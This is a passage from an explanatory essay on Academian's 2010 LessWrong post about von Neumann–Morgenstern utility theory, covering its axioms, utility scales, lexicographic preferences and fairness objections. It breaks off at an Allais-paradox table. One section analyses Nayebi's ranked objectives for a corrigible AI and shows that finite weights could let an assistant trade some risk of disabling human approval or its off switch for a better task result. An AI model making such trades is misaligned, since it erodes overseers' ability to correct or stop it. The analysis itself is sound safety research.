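# Academian's "VNM expected utility theory: uses, abuses, and interpretation" (LessWrong, 2010)

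## What does the theorem say, and what do its utility numbers measure?

Expected utility theory is the standard account in economics and philosophy of how a rational agent chooses when outcomes are uncertain. The agent assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Daniel Bernoulli proposed something like this in 1738 to explain why sensible people don't simply maximize their average winnings, but he gave no reason why average utility should be what counts. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern supplied one in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944; full proof added in the 1947 edition). Starting from preferences alone, they listed four conditions and proved that any agent whose preferences meet all four chooses as if it were maximizing the average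 of some utility function. This result is called the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) theorem.

Academian (2010) defended the theorem in *VNM expected utility theory*, posted on 17 April 2010 on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in rationality. Academian thought readers were warier of the theorem than they needed to be. Some confused its utility with that of Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who judged actions by the pleasure and pain they cause. Others doubted that a rational agent has to obey the four conditions. Academian is almost certainly Andrew Critch, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley. The essay *Deliberate Grad School* appears under the same account, and the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organization Critch co-founded, credits it to him.

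### The axioms and the proof

The theorem is about lotteries. A lottery, or gamble, is a list of outcomes with a known probability for each, and pA + (1−p)B stands for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. A and B may themselves be lotteries. Write A ≻ B when the agent prefers A, A ~ B when it is indifferent, and A ≿ B when it finds A at least as good. The four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* and LessWrong's *VNM Theorem* give in slightly different wordings, are these:

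- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Either A ≻ B, or B ≻ A, or A ~ B.
- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C.
- Continuity: if A ≿ B ≿ C, there is some probability p at which pA + (1−p)C ~ B.
- Independence: for any C and any p above 0, A ≿ B if and only if pA + (1−p)C ≿ pB + (1−p)C. Mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery, at the same probability, never changes which one the agent prefers.

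The theorem needs the "if" half of the last condition, which goes from the ranking of the mixtures back to the ranking of A and B. Without it, an agent could count any chance of a prize, however small, as exactly as good as the prize itself, and rank only the certainty of missing out below that. This agent satisfies the other three conditions and the "only if" half of independence, but no expected utility can represent its preferences, because a 1% chance and a 99% chance of the prize would need the same expected utility.

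An agent's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that A ≿ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B). Here EU(L), the expected utility of a lottery L, is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility: EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

The proof assigns each outcome a utility by comparing it with lotteries between the best and worst outcomes. By continuity, every other outcome is exactly as good as some lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst with probability 1−p, and that p is the outcome's utility. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Cardiff then has utility 1, Amsterdam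 0 and Bangkok 3/4.

The traveller is now offered a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam. By independence, replacing Bangkok with the Cardiff–Amsterdam lottery makes the toss no better or worse. The result is a two-stage lottery, and the theorem assumes that the agent considers only the final probabilities of such a lottery. The total chance of Cardiff is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, which is also the expected utility of the toss. Every lottery can be reduced in this way to one between the best and worst outcomes, where the chance of the best outcome equals the original lottery's expected utility. Independence also ensures that the agent prefers a larger chance of the best outcome to a smaller one, so it prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The converse, that anyone who maximizes the expectation of some function satisfies all four axioms, is easier to prove.

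The 0 and 1 at the ends of the scale were arbitrary. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok gets 4, which is still three quarters of the way up. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does a·u + b for any constant b and any positive a, and no other function does. Changing the scale preserves the ratios between gaps, so the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on either scale. But "Cardiff is a third better than Bangkok" is true only on the first scale.

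VNM utilities contain more information than a ranking of outcomes, because preferences between lotteries also determine the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes. Suppose four outcomes, ranked from worst to best, are labeled 0, 2, 4 and 5. An even chance of the middle two averages 3, and an even chance of the best and worst averages 2.5. Changing the top label to 10 preserves the ranking but raises the second average to 5, which is now the higher of the two. Averages of rank labels are therefore meaningless.

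### What a utility of 0.3 measures

In Academian's example, someone refuses to give up $100 for a 10% chance of $1,000 and a 90% chance of nothing. The gamble pays $100 on average, so a person who cared only about average dollars would be indifferent. Set u($0) = 0 and u($1,000) = 1, and suppose this person finds $100 just as good as a 30% chance of $1,000, so that u($100) = 0.3. The gamble's expected utility is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, which is less than 0.3, so the person keeps the $100. The calculation needs no separate penalty for risk because the value of 0.3 already reflects the person's caution.

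One commenter, thomblake, thought that this could not be the whole of risk aversion. He imagined someone for whom $100 has utility 1 and $1,000 has utility 100, but who would still practically always take a sure $100 over a chance of $1,000, and asked whether that is simply irrational. Another commenter, pengvado, said yes, because a person who is averse to risk in each separate change of wealth is not optimizing any consistent function of total wealth. That is true, but the more basic problem is that 1 and 100 cannot be this person's VNM utilities. VNM utilities come from choices between lotteries, so if someone takes a sure $100 over a 10% chance of $1,000, their u($100) is above a tenth of their u($1,000). Thomblake's numbers must measure something else, perhaps the pleasure the money would bring. The person would violate an axiom, continuity, only by turning down every chance of $1,000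 short of certainty.

VNM utilities show which risks a person would take to get one outcome instead of another, but not why. One person may value $100 at 0.3 because another $900 would bring little extra joy. Someone else may enjoy every dollar equally but hate gambling, and their VNM utilities can be identical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the theorem important for measuring the strength of a rational agent's preferences, which seems fair if "strength" means willingness to take risks.

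### Six things VNM utility is not

*VNM expected utility theory* gives six warnings, taken from the Wikipedia article on the theorem. VNM utility is not meant for predicting the behavior of irrational individuals, and Academian's example is real people in a real economy. Experiments in which people violate the axioms therefore do not refute the theorem, because it applies only to agents who satisfy them. VNM utility is meant to characterize decisions, not to measure well-being.

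VNM utility also applies to outcomes, not items. The utility of owning a left shoe depends a good deal on whether one also owns the right shoe, so the left shoe has no VNM utility of its own. For the same reason, having two dollars need not have twice the utility of having one.

The remaining warnings follow from the arbitrary scale. Because u is fixed only up to a multiple and a constant, Academian notes, people often work with differences such as u(X) − u(Y), which cancel the constant but not the multiple. The theorem therefore gives no basis for comparing or adding the utilities of different people. Two travellers may have the same preferences over the three holidays and all lotteries among them, so their choices would not reveal that the holidays range from living hell to a dream come true for one and from bad to quite bad for the other. The last warning is that an agent cannot meaningfully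 sacrifice VNM utility for others.

Academian later added that the agent must know the probabilities as they are presented, and that they must come from a source whose workings do not matter to the agent; otherwise the proof fails. The first condition limits where the theorem applies. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit may have good weather statistics and still have to judge how well they apply to that day. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory deals with such cases by deriving the agent's probabilities, as well as its utilities, from its preferences. The substitution step in the proof needs the second condition. If the traveller enjoys (or resents) having a coin decide, then "Bangkok" and "Bangkok after a coin toss" are different outcomes, and the proof cannot substitute one for the other. Much of the dispute over the independence axiom starts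 with agents of this kind.

### Why nobody can sacrifice VNM utility

Generosity looks like a counterexample. A woman who spends her holiday money on her brother's rent and stays at home seems to have given up some of her utility for his.

Suppose a woman pays her brother's rent, so that he can keep his flat, instead of taking a holiday. Her VNM utility function ranks outcomes as her choices do, so the outcome in which he keeps his flat has the higher number, and she has not given up any VNM utility. Sacrificing VNM utility would mean preferring the option she ranked lower, which is why Academian calls it a contradiction. The theorem doesn't assume that people are selfish. Her brother's housing can enter her utility function just as her own holiday does, and a complete altruist can satisfy the axioms as well as a selfish person can.

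She did give up welfare, meaning how well her own life goes. Academian draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who with Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin separated two senses of "utility" in *Back to Bentham?* (1997). Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a choice. Experienced utility is the pleasure or pain the outcome brings, which is what Bentham had in mind. A person can have more experienced utility than a neighbour, or give some up for the neighbour's sake. Academian agrees with Kahneman that any total or average of well-being should add up something like experienced utility, but prefers to call it "welfare". Academian concedes that the two quantities are probably closely correlated in most people's lives, but not closely enough to estimate one from the other.

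Whether it is a contradiction to say that an agent sacrifices its own VNM utility depends on what a preference is. If preferences are what choices reveal, it is a contradiction. If they are states of mind, a person can act against them, out of weakness or because of a promise, and end up with an outcome she ranks lower. Matt Simpson, whose earlier post Academian had cited as a warning against confusing VNM utility with Bentham's, made a related point in the comments. He said his post had been about people using utility functions to model two different things, behaviour and preferences. The theorem does not depend on which view of preference is right. For an agent that always acts on its preferences, the two models coincide, and such an agent cannot sacrifice VNM utility.

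### Adding utilities up

If VNM utilities do not measure individual welfare, their sum does not measure group welfare, but Academian still finds a use for such sums. For example, a group might need to decide how much vacation each member gets, or which charity should receive its funds. Every member states a VNM utility for each outcome, and the group picks the outcome with the highest total. Without further rules, this rewards whoever states the largest numbers. The theorem does not rule this out, since any positive multiple of a utility function represents the same preferences. The group therefore fixes the mean and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of each member's numbers, which determines both the arbitrary multiplier and the arbitrary added constant.

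Suppose Ann rates three projects 0, 60 and 100, and Ben rates them 3, 2.5 and 0. In the normalized rows, each person's ratings have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's ratings | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Ben's ratings | 3 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Raw total | 3 | 62.5 | 100 |
| Ann, normalized | −1.30 | 0.16 | 1.14 |
| Ben, normalized | 0.89 | 0.51 | −1.40 |
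| Normalized total | −0.41 | 0.67 | −0.26 |

The third project, Ann's favourite and Ben's least favourite, has the highest raw total only because Ann uses bigger numbers. If Ben had multiplied all his ratings by 1,000, the first project would have won, even though his preferences would be the same. After normalization, the winner is the second project, which Ann likes well enough and Ben likes almost as much as his favourite.

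Now suppose that the three projects are charities in a country that Ann and Ben will never visit, so neither will be better off whichever charity gets the money. The normalized numbers still determine how much each person can influence the decision. This is what Academian means by the claim that sharing decision utility is sharing power, not welfare. The choice of scale therefore affects how much power each person has. Another method that Academian mentions is to set everyone's utility at 0 for $0 and 1 for $1. A rich person barely notices an extra dollar, so everything else that person cares about would get enormous numbers on this scale, and the rich would dominate the vote.

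Academian proposed the scheme without arguing that it was a good system. Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord later argued for its central device in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (2020). They compared several ways of putting different people's utilities, or the verdicts of different moral theories, on a common scale, and argued that equalizing the variance is the most plausible way to give each person or theory an equal say. They gave two proofs that variance normalization has desirable properties its rivals lack, but also showed that different starting assumptions would favour other methods.

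The result depends, awkwardly, on which options are on the list. If we add a fourth project that Ann rates at −400 and Ben at 1.5, it stretches Ann's scale so much that her differences among the other three shrink, and the first project now beats the second by 1.39 to 1.26. Most of Ann's influence goes to blocking a project that had no chance of winning. Fixing the mean and variance over a long run of decisions, as Academian suggested, should reduce this effect, since a single dreadful option then counts for less.

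Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong writer, had also objected to adding utilities when there is only a single decision, in an article called *Extreme risks: when not to use expected utility*. Academian quotes his example, in which one project gives one util, a unit of utility, to each person on the planet. Another gives slightly over twelve billion utils to one random person and takes one util from everyone else. With a little over six billion people, both projects produce the same total, and each person's expectation is one util under either. If there were trillions of such projects, the luck would even out and the choice would not matter. With only one, Armstrong thought it "peculiar" to argue that there are no rational grounds for preferring either.

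Academian agrees about the case but disagrees about what it refutes. The second project distributes power unfairly, so whoever makes the decision may give that outcome a low VNM utility and avoid it. Armstrong's example then counts against blindly maximizing the group's total, not against expected utility. This reply seems right, because the axioms do not require a chooser to care about totals. An agent may rank a lopsided world below an even one while remaining indifferent when trillions of draws would make things nearly even anyway. But the theorem offers no guidance on how much inequality to accept, since it can represent an egalitarian's preferences as well as those of someone who gambles with other people's fortunes.

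Academian also admits that fixing means and variances does not guarantee the same fairness in a one-shot choice. Armstrong's numbers could hardly arise under that scheme. If a person's ratings of n options have mean 0 and variance 1, the highest possible score is the square root of n − 1, so a score of twelve billion would need more than 10²⁰ options. Armstrong's utils must be on another scale, and the example works better as an objection to adding up welfare. Academian compares it to Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, the result that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members all live very well. The comparison is loose, because Parfit's problem comes from adding people, while Armstrong's population stays the same size and one member gets nearly everything.

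## Must a rational agent put a price on everything?

Academian calls continuity the biggest shortcoming of VNM theory as an account of how a rational agent should choose. Suppose a man prefers green socks to red ones and would also like to live forever. Continuity requires him to be willing to give up some chance of immortality, however tiny, to get the green pair. Academian thinks he can rationally refuse every such trade, but on the harshest reading of the axiom, a man who does so isn't allowed to prefer green socks at all.

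The continuity axiom requires only that an agent assign a value above zero, however small, to something he prefers having to not having. He may value green socks at a billionth of immortality, or at one part in a googol (10¹⁰⁰).

### Choosing without continuity

Economists call preferences like his lexicographic, because they work like alphabetical order, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. Academian describes them with two utility functions, one for a "Big" context, whose outcomes include immortality and human extinction, and one for a "Small" context with only socks and ice cream. The agent picks the lottery with the higher expected Big utility and looks at Small utility only to break a tie.

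The table compares three lotteries. The last column gives their expected utility for a different agent, who assigns a utility of 1 to immortality and one millionth to green socks.

| | Chance of immortality | Socks | Expected utility for the second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | red | 0.1 |
| Y | 10% | green | 0.100001 |
| Z | 9.9999999% | green | 0.100000999 |

Both agents like Y best. The lexicographic agent puts X second, because Z offers a slightly lower chance of immortality. The other agent puts Z second, because it values the green socks a thousand times as much as the chance of immortality it gives up to get them.

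The lexicographic ranking, Y over X over Z, violates continuity, which requires some mixture of Y and Z to be exactly as good as X. Every mixture of Y and Z comes with green socks, but any chance of Z lowers the overall chance of immortality below 10%, so the agent prefers X. Without any chance of Z, the mixture is just Y, which the agent prefers to X. So no mixture is exactly as good as X.

Melvin Hausner worked out a theory of such agents for the RAND Corporation in 1952, and Peter Fishburn gave a more direct derivation in *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971). *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1989) states that, when the number of outcomes is finite, an agent satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if a ranked list of utilities represents its preferences. With n outcomes, the list needs at most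 n − 1 entries.

The proof finds the utilities one at a time. A lottery over n outcomes has n − 1 free probabilities, because they must sum to 1, so the differences between lotteries span a space of n − 1 dimensions. The first utility scores lotteries so that the agent never prefers the lower-scoring of two. It may still give two lotteries the same score when the agent prefers one of them. The differences between equally scored lotteries span a space with fewer dimensions, and the proof looks for the next utility there. It stops when the agent is indifferent between any lotteries that are still tied, or when no dimensions are left.

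Continuity would also fail if immortality had infinite utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains this in discussing Pascal's Wager, the argument that any chance of eternal life with God is worth betting on. But an agent with infinite utility for immortality would not care whether its chance of getting it was 1% or 99%, because 1% of infinity is as much as 99% of it. A ranked list avoids this problem, because 0.99 is greater than 0.01 in the first place on the list. Other theorists use number systems that contain infinitely large numbers of different sizes.

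### The contextual strength interpretation

Academian would rather keep all four axioms and narrow what "prefer" means in them. A context is a set of possible outcomes, and a preference is strong in a context if it is comparable, in some non-zero ratio, to the strongest preferences there. VNM preference covers only strong preferences, so VNM indifference means only that the agent would not give up any chance of the important things to get one option instead of the other. Academian calls this the contextual strength interpretation and also uses it to defend the independence axiom.

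For the lexicographic agent, this means keeping the top utility and discarding the rest. X and Y both have a top utility of 0.1, so the agent is VNM-indifferent between them and VNM-prefers either one to Z. An ordinary expected utility represents this coarser ranking, so continuity holds again. When the only options involve socks and ice cream, the preference for green socks is strong enough to count. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* derives a related formal result from the VNM theorem for preferences that are continuous only within part of the set of options.

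The theorem still holds, but it covers less than before. The agent will still choose Y over X every time, but its VNM utilities for the bigger context don't reflect this preference.

The interpretation also needs a top utility to exist. With finitely many outcomes it always does, unless the agent is indifferent between everything. Blume and colleagues show that it is unique up to a positive multiple and a constant, like an ordinary VNM utility. The second utility is less definite. It counts only when the first is tied, so adding any multiple of the first to it changes no choices. Academian's claim, citing Fishburn, that the top function is almost exactly like VNM utility is therefore right for finite lists. But Nakamura (2000) points out in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility* that Hausner's general method does not determine how long the list is, and that Fishburn needed an extra axiom to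 make it finite.

With infinitely many outcomes, an agent may have no strongest preferences. For example, it might face an endless series of heavens, where it prefers any chance of the second to the certainty of the first, any chance of the third to the certainty of the second, and so on. To compare two lotteries, the agent finds the highest heaven whose probability differs between them and chooses the lottery that gives that heaven the higher probability. As long as each lottery has finitely many possible results, this agent satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence. But by Academian's definition none of its preferences is strong, and it is VNM-indifferent between all the heavens.

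Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, shows that a stronger independence principle excludes agents like this. The usual axiom covers mixtures of finitely many lotteries. Russell extends it to infinite mixtures, so that improving any component with positive probability, without making another worse, improves the whole. A lottery with a 1/2 chance of the first heaven, 1/4 of the second, 1/8 of the third and so on is better than any single heaven, because it always includes some chance of a higher one. Replacing each heaven in it with a ticket for the same lottery therefore improves every component, so the whole must be better. But a lottery that always pays out a ticket for itself is just the original lottery, which would have to be better than itself. Under Russell's principle, the list of utilities can be infinite but must have a first entry.

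### How often would the socks matter?

In the comments on *VNM expected utility theory*, the user Unknowns doubted that anyone ranks immortality infinitely far above socks. Suppose someone would swap green socks for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a good meal, the meal for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a holiday, and so on, reaching immortality after ten steps. The socks are then worth 10⁻³⁰ of immortality, which is tiny but not zero. Anyone who accepts every step but refuses to trade any chance of immortality for socks is inconsistent. Unknowns thought that such a chain always exists in practice. But this is a claim about people, so someone who would never risk immortality for an earthly prize can still reject the last step without contradiction.

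Academian replied by imagining an AI whose main goal is to make a light as bright as possible and whose secondary goal is to make it redder. Academian asked whether the AI would be irrational if its designers had made it unwilling to trade one for the other. Unknowns agreed that a perfect AI could have such goals consistently, but thought it would completely ignore the secondary goal.

Another commenter, Liron, gave the reason. If such an AI had its secondary goal in a wrapped box, it would not bother to open it, because it would do better to flap its arms in case the butterfly effect raised the chance of its main goal by one in a googol. Liron concluded that lexicographic values are irrational because they make an AI a less effective optimizer. But the AI is less effective only at achieving its secondary goal, and by its own ranking it is right to give that up for any increase in the chance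 of its main goal.

Douglas_Knight added that an agent rarely needs a tie-breaker, since it can usually measure its main goal more closely instead. Matt Simpson thought that secondary preferences "may as well not exist".

CronoDAS used an analogy to suggest how a secondary goal might still matter. In theory a cup of coffee never quite cools to room temperature, but in practice the difference soon becomes too small to distinguish from random fluctuations in the thermometer reading. Perhaps small differences in expected utility are also lost in noise, and the agent can then turn to its secondary goal. Academian liked the idea but objected that if more thinking could reduce the noise, the agent should think harder. The best example Academian could find was a decision with a deadline, such as bidding in the last seconds of two simultaneous eBay auctions for socks.

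Treating small differences as ties can make an agent's preferences intransitive. Suppose an agent ignores any difference in its chance of immortality below one in a billion, and someone offers it a series of swaps, each of which brings slightly nicer socks but lowers that chance by half a billionth. The agent accepts every swap, and after 200 million of them its chance of immortality has fallen by ten percentage points. It would have refused to give up that much for nicer socks in a single trade. A deadline avoids this problem only if the agent has no idea which option is better for its main goal. A strictly lexicographic agent with even a rough guess has to follow it.

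Academian argued that because ties are rare, lexicographic utility is "0% likely" to give a different answer from VNM utility, so one might as well use the simpler theory. Whether this works depends on which VNM utility function we have in mind. The lexicographic agent nearly always agrees with an agent that cares only about immortality, but not with the agent in the table, which values green socks at a millionth of immortality and takes Z over X. Almost any choice about socks slightly changes the risk of an early death, if only because one pair is further away, so a lexicographic agent would practically always choose its socks for their effect on survival. Academian's reply saves the formula, but the preference for green socks would almost never affect a choice.

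This makes the socks a poor example of the problem. A man who regularly wears green socks because he likes them is probably either accepting tiny risks for their sake or not noticing the risks. If he is accepting them, he already satisfies continuity in this case and is bothered only by hearing the price. Liron had a good answer to that, which was that even if the price of green socks is some unimaginably small fraction of a human life, it is "a bargain" rather than insultingly high.

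None of this shows that rationality requires continuity. A preference that never affects a choice is useless but not incoherent. Russell finds the arguments for continuity weaker than those for the extended independence principle, and suggests that continuity may be only a convenient simplification.

Ties are also common in some settings. Blume and colleagues describe an investor, from the work of the economist John Chipman, who minimizes the chance of ruin and uses expected wealth only to break ties. Investments with no risk of ruin all tie, so the investor chooses among them by expected wealth. But when every option carries some risk, the investor would choose a 1% chance of ruin with an expected gain of $1 million over a 1.0001% chance with an expected gain of $1 billion.

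### Living forever and dying out

Academian thought that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, had implicitly rejected continuity. Yudkowsky had written, "I love life without limit or upper bound." He said there was no finite N for which he would prefer an 80.0001% chance of living N years to a lottery with an 80% chance of living forever and a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex years (10 to the power of a googol). Academian suggested that Yudkowsky might rank immortality on a scale that trumps all finite lifespans.

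JGWeissman, a commenter, showed that the quotation need not violate continuity. Yudkowsky is skeptical of infinite sets and treats infinity as the limit of finite quantities, so "forever" can be read as some finite number of years, M, that is large enough to make the second lottery better. M may depend on N and on the gap between the probabilities. Someone whose utility equals the number of years lived has such preferences, and for that person M never needs to exceed N by much more than a millionth of N. Academian objected that immortality only means having no time of death, which involves no infinite sets, and the two argued about this for some time.

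The comparison is compatible with continuity even if "forever" means forever. If immortality has a utility of 1, immediate death has a utility of 0, and the utility of finite lives rises toward 0.9 as they get longer, then the first lottery is always worth less than 0.721 and the second is worth at least 0.8. Yudkowsky would violate continuity only if he preferred every chance of immortality, however small, to some finite life that he values more than death. The words "without limit or upper bound" are harder to reconcile with continuity. If the utility of finite lives grows without limit and immortality is better than all of them, no real number is large enough to be the utility of immortality. JGWeissman's reading avoids this problem because it removes immortality from the outcomes.

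Academian similarly argues that the existential disasters in Stuart Armstrong's argument against independence call for a separate utility function, for a context that contains only such disasters. For example, someone might choose between a 90% chance of extinction by nuclear war and a 60% chance of extinction by nuclear war plus a 30% chance of extinction by asteroids. Both lotteries leave a 10% chance that nothing happens. If the person prefers the second enough to give up a little of that 10%, asteroids have the higher utility. With nuclear war at −100, asteroids at −99 and nothing at 0, the lotteries have expected utilities of −90 and −89.7, and the person would accept about 0.3 percentage points more risk of an asteroid strike to get the second.

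The commenter wedrifid objected that the person might just like not knowing which disaster is coming. Academian accepted that the inference holds only for someone who satisfies the axioms, and added a footnote saying so.

In lexicographic theory, the utility function for disasters could take absolute priority over the everyday one. Academian finds this reassuring because a person could then assign finite numbers to extinctions without ever gambling with them for socks or ice cream. But Liron's box is a problem here too, because someone who ranked extinction this way would have to give up every ordinary pleasure for any reduction in the risk, even a reduction of one in a googol.

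### Ranked objectives for AI agents

Ranked goals appeal to AI designers because an AI that puts safety strictly before its task would never trade safety away. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes five ranked objectives for a corrigible AI, one that lets people correct it or shut it down. In order of priority, they are deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task.

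In the simplest version, an AI assistant plays a one-round game. It can disable its off switch and act, shut itself down, or propose an action and wait for a human to approve it or switch the assistant off. Waiting scores +1 for deference, and the other two options each score −1. Ties are normal because all the ways of waiting get the same score. Lower-priority objectives then decide between them.

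Nayebi's combination is a weighted sum of the five scores, although Nayebi calls it lexicographic. The weights must be far enough apart that no gain on the lower objectives can make up for acting without approval. Suppose the task score lies between −1 and 1 and any irreversible step scores −1 on the fourth objective. Weights of 8, 6, 4, 3 and 1 then meet all of Nayebi's conditions, and Nayebi proves that the best policy is always to wait.

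This is a single real-valued utility, so it satisfies continuity, and the assistant would accept some risk of losing deference for a better task result. With these weights, acting without approval instead of waiting lowers utility by 16 points, and going from the worst task result to the best raises it by 2. If the other scores stay the same, the assistant would accept up to a one-in-eight chance of losing deference for a certain 2-point gain. The one-round game never offers this trade, because the assistant decides whether to wait. The size of these gaps would matter a great deal if useful actions carried a small risk of accidentally disabling the switch.

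A strict ranking would rule out trading a higher objective for lower ones, but it would bring back the problem of the unopened box. An AI has to learn to estimate its objectives, and its estimates of the first one will almost never be exactly equal for two options. Under a strict ranking, meaningless errors in those estimates would decide nearly everything, and the other four objectives would hardly ever matter. With finite weights, a small error in estimating the first objective has only a small effect. Nayebi proves that in the one-round game the probability of a safety failure is at most proportional to the combined error in the AI's learned objectives and its planning. For the weights above, the bound is five thirds of that error. Wider gaps between the weights would lower the bound, but Nayebi's proofs assume fixed gaps and leave a way of adjusting them automatically to future work.

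## Can a rational agent care how the result is decided?

Most rivals to expected utility theory weaken or drop the independence axiom. In *VNM expected utility theory*, Academian presents what seemed the best argument for doing so. A parent has one car to give away and is indifferent between her son getting it (S) and her daughter getting it (D). She would still rather toss a fair coin for it (F), because that gives both children a chance.

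The parent's preference for the coin toss violates the independence axiom. She is indifferent between S and D, so the axiom requires her to stay indifferent when each is mixed half and half with S. Mixing S with S gives S, and mixing D with S gives the coin toss, so the toss must be exactly as good to her as either sure gift. The same conclusion follows from utilities, because the toss is worth the average of u(S) and u(D), which cannot be higher than both.

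The economist Peter Diamond used an example like this in 1967 against John Harsanyi, who had argued for a form of utilitarianism by assuming that society's preferences obey the axioms. Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) gives a version with a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She tosses a coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin argues that his mother should toss again, because she preferred a toss to simply giving Abigail the treat. She replies that he has had his chance.

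### Is the toss part of the outcome?

Liron thought the problem came from describing the outcomes too coarsely. Getting the car after a coin toss is a different outcome from getting it because a parent decided. Liron gave the first a utility of 10.1 and the second 10, whichever child gets the car. The toss then has an expected utility of 10.1 and beats both sure gifts without violating independence.

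Academian had suggested the same repair but thought it undermined the theorem, whose proof needs a source of chance that the agent doesn't care about. A later commenter disagreed, arguing that if the parent cares about the toss, the original descriptions of the outcomes were incomplete, and the theorem applies once they include it. She would be a counterexample only if she valued two lotteries differently even when they gave the same fully described outcomes the same probabilities.

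The commenter is right that expected utility can describe this parent. Liron's numbers also have a definite meaning if there is another source of chance that the parent doesn't care about. Suppose the car might break down for good before she hands it over, and that having no car to give has a utility of 0. She would then accept just under a 1% risk of a breakdown to hold the toss, because 0.99 × 10.1 is almost exactly 10.

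But Academian has a point about the proof. The theorem assumes she has preferences over every lottery on the outcomes, including one in which "my son wins a fair toss" is certain. Nobody can offer her that lottery, because a toss he is certain to win isn't fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists such impossible options among the standard worries about describing outcomes more finely. If she has no preferences over them, the theorem doesn't prove that she has a utility function.

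Academian's solution was to switch to axioms that the mathematician Ethan Bolker published in the 1960s. They support the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which an agent ranks propositions instead of lotteries. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. "I toss the coin" can come true with either child winning, so if each outcome is worth 10.1, the toss is too. The parent can rank "I toss the coin and my son wins" as a piece of news, without supposing that anyone could arrange it.

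The drawback is that her preferences no longer determine her probabilities. Suppose someone thinks that a bad, a neutral and a good result are equally likely, and gives them desirabilities of −1, 0 and 1. Probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, with desirabilities of −2, 0 and 2/3, produce the same ranking of the three results and of every combination of them. Academian thought the benefits easily outweighed this drawback. It is certainly minor for a parent who already knows that the coin is fair, because once the probabilities are fixed, her desirabilities are as definite as VNM utilities.

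*Counterfactual Desirability* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2017) extends Jeffrey's theory so that the value of what happens can depend on what could have happened. A parent can then value her son having the car more if her daughter might have won it, and still maximize desirability.

### Is the preference too weak to count?

Academian's other reply keeps the coarse outcomes and relies on the contextual strength interpretation. Under this interpretation, VNM indifference means only that the parent wouldn't give up any chance of something important. If the outcomes include a death, being indifferent between S, D and F commits her to very little. If they include only who gets a car, it means that she won't accept any added risk of neither child getting one. She may prefer the toss when it adds no such risk, but she can't prefer a lottery with a 49% chance of S, a 49% chance of D and a 2% chance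 of no car to a sure gift. If a car has utility 1 and no car has utility 0, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.98 and the sure gift has a utility of 1. Academian finds this reasonable because the parent can flip a mental coin, give her son the car and favour her daughter some other time.

Fairness here cannot be a lower-ranked utility, like the one for green socks, because every utility in a lexicographic list averages over probabilities. The toss's value is therefore halfway between those of S and D at every level, so the toss ties with them if they are equal at every level and otherwise ranks between them. A parent who prefers the toss to both sure gifts violates independence even in Hausner's theory, and Academian's reply only keeps the violation out of her VNM utilities.

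The reply fails completely if the parent would accept even a one-in-a-million chance of no car to hold the toss. A toss also always takes some effort and adds some risk, since she has to find a coin and call the children together, and someone could steal the car in the meantime. A parent who goes to this trouble is probably already accepting a slightly worse prospect for the sake of fairness. In some cases, there is also no way to make it up to the loser later. Stefánsson and Bradley describe two patients with an equal claim to a single donated kidney, and a common thought is that a fair lottery should decide who gets it. A doctor might well accept a slightly riskier delay to hold that lottery.

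Wedrifid's objection to the extinction example involved a different preference, for not knowing which disaster is coming. Academian added in a footnote that neither VNM nor Hausner utilities can usefully model this preference, and that calling agents with it rational would be "a normative step backward". Defining outcomes more finely helps little. A 50–40 split between nuclear war and asteroids involves a different amount of uncertainty from a 60–30 split, so it needs new outcomes with new utilities, and we can't apply what we learn from one lottery to the next.

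Benja Fallenstein's 2012 LessWrong post *Why You Must Maximize Expected Utility* gives a good way to distinguish the two preferences. Suppose the parent could instead ask the children's crazy old kindergarten teacher which child was better behaved, and thinks either answer equally likely. If the parent would toss a coin but wouldn't ask the teacher, she cares about the procedure and not about uncertainty for its own sake.

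### The Allais paradox

In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais published an example that is more damaging because it involves large sums of money and no one else's feelings. In the version in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (Thoma, 2018), a random draw from 100 tickets decides the prize. People choose between options 1A and 1B, and separately between 2A and 2B.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
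|---|---|---|---|
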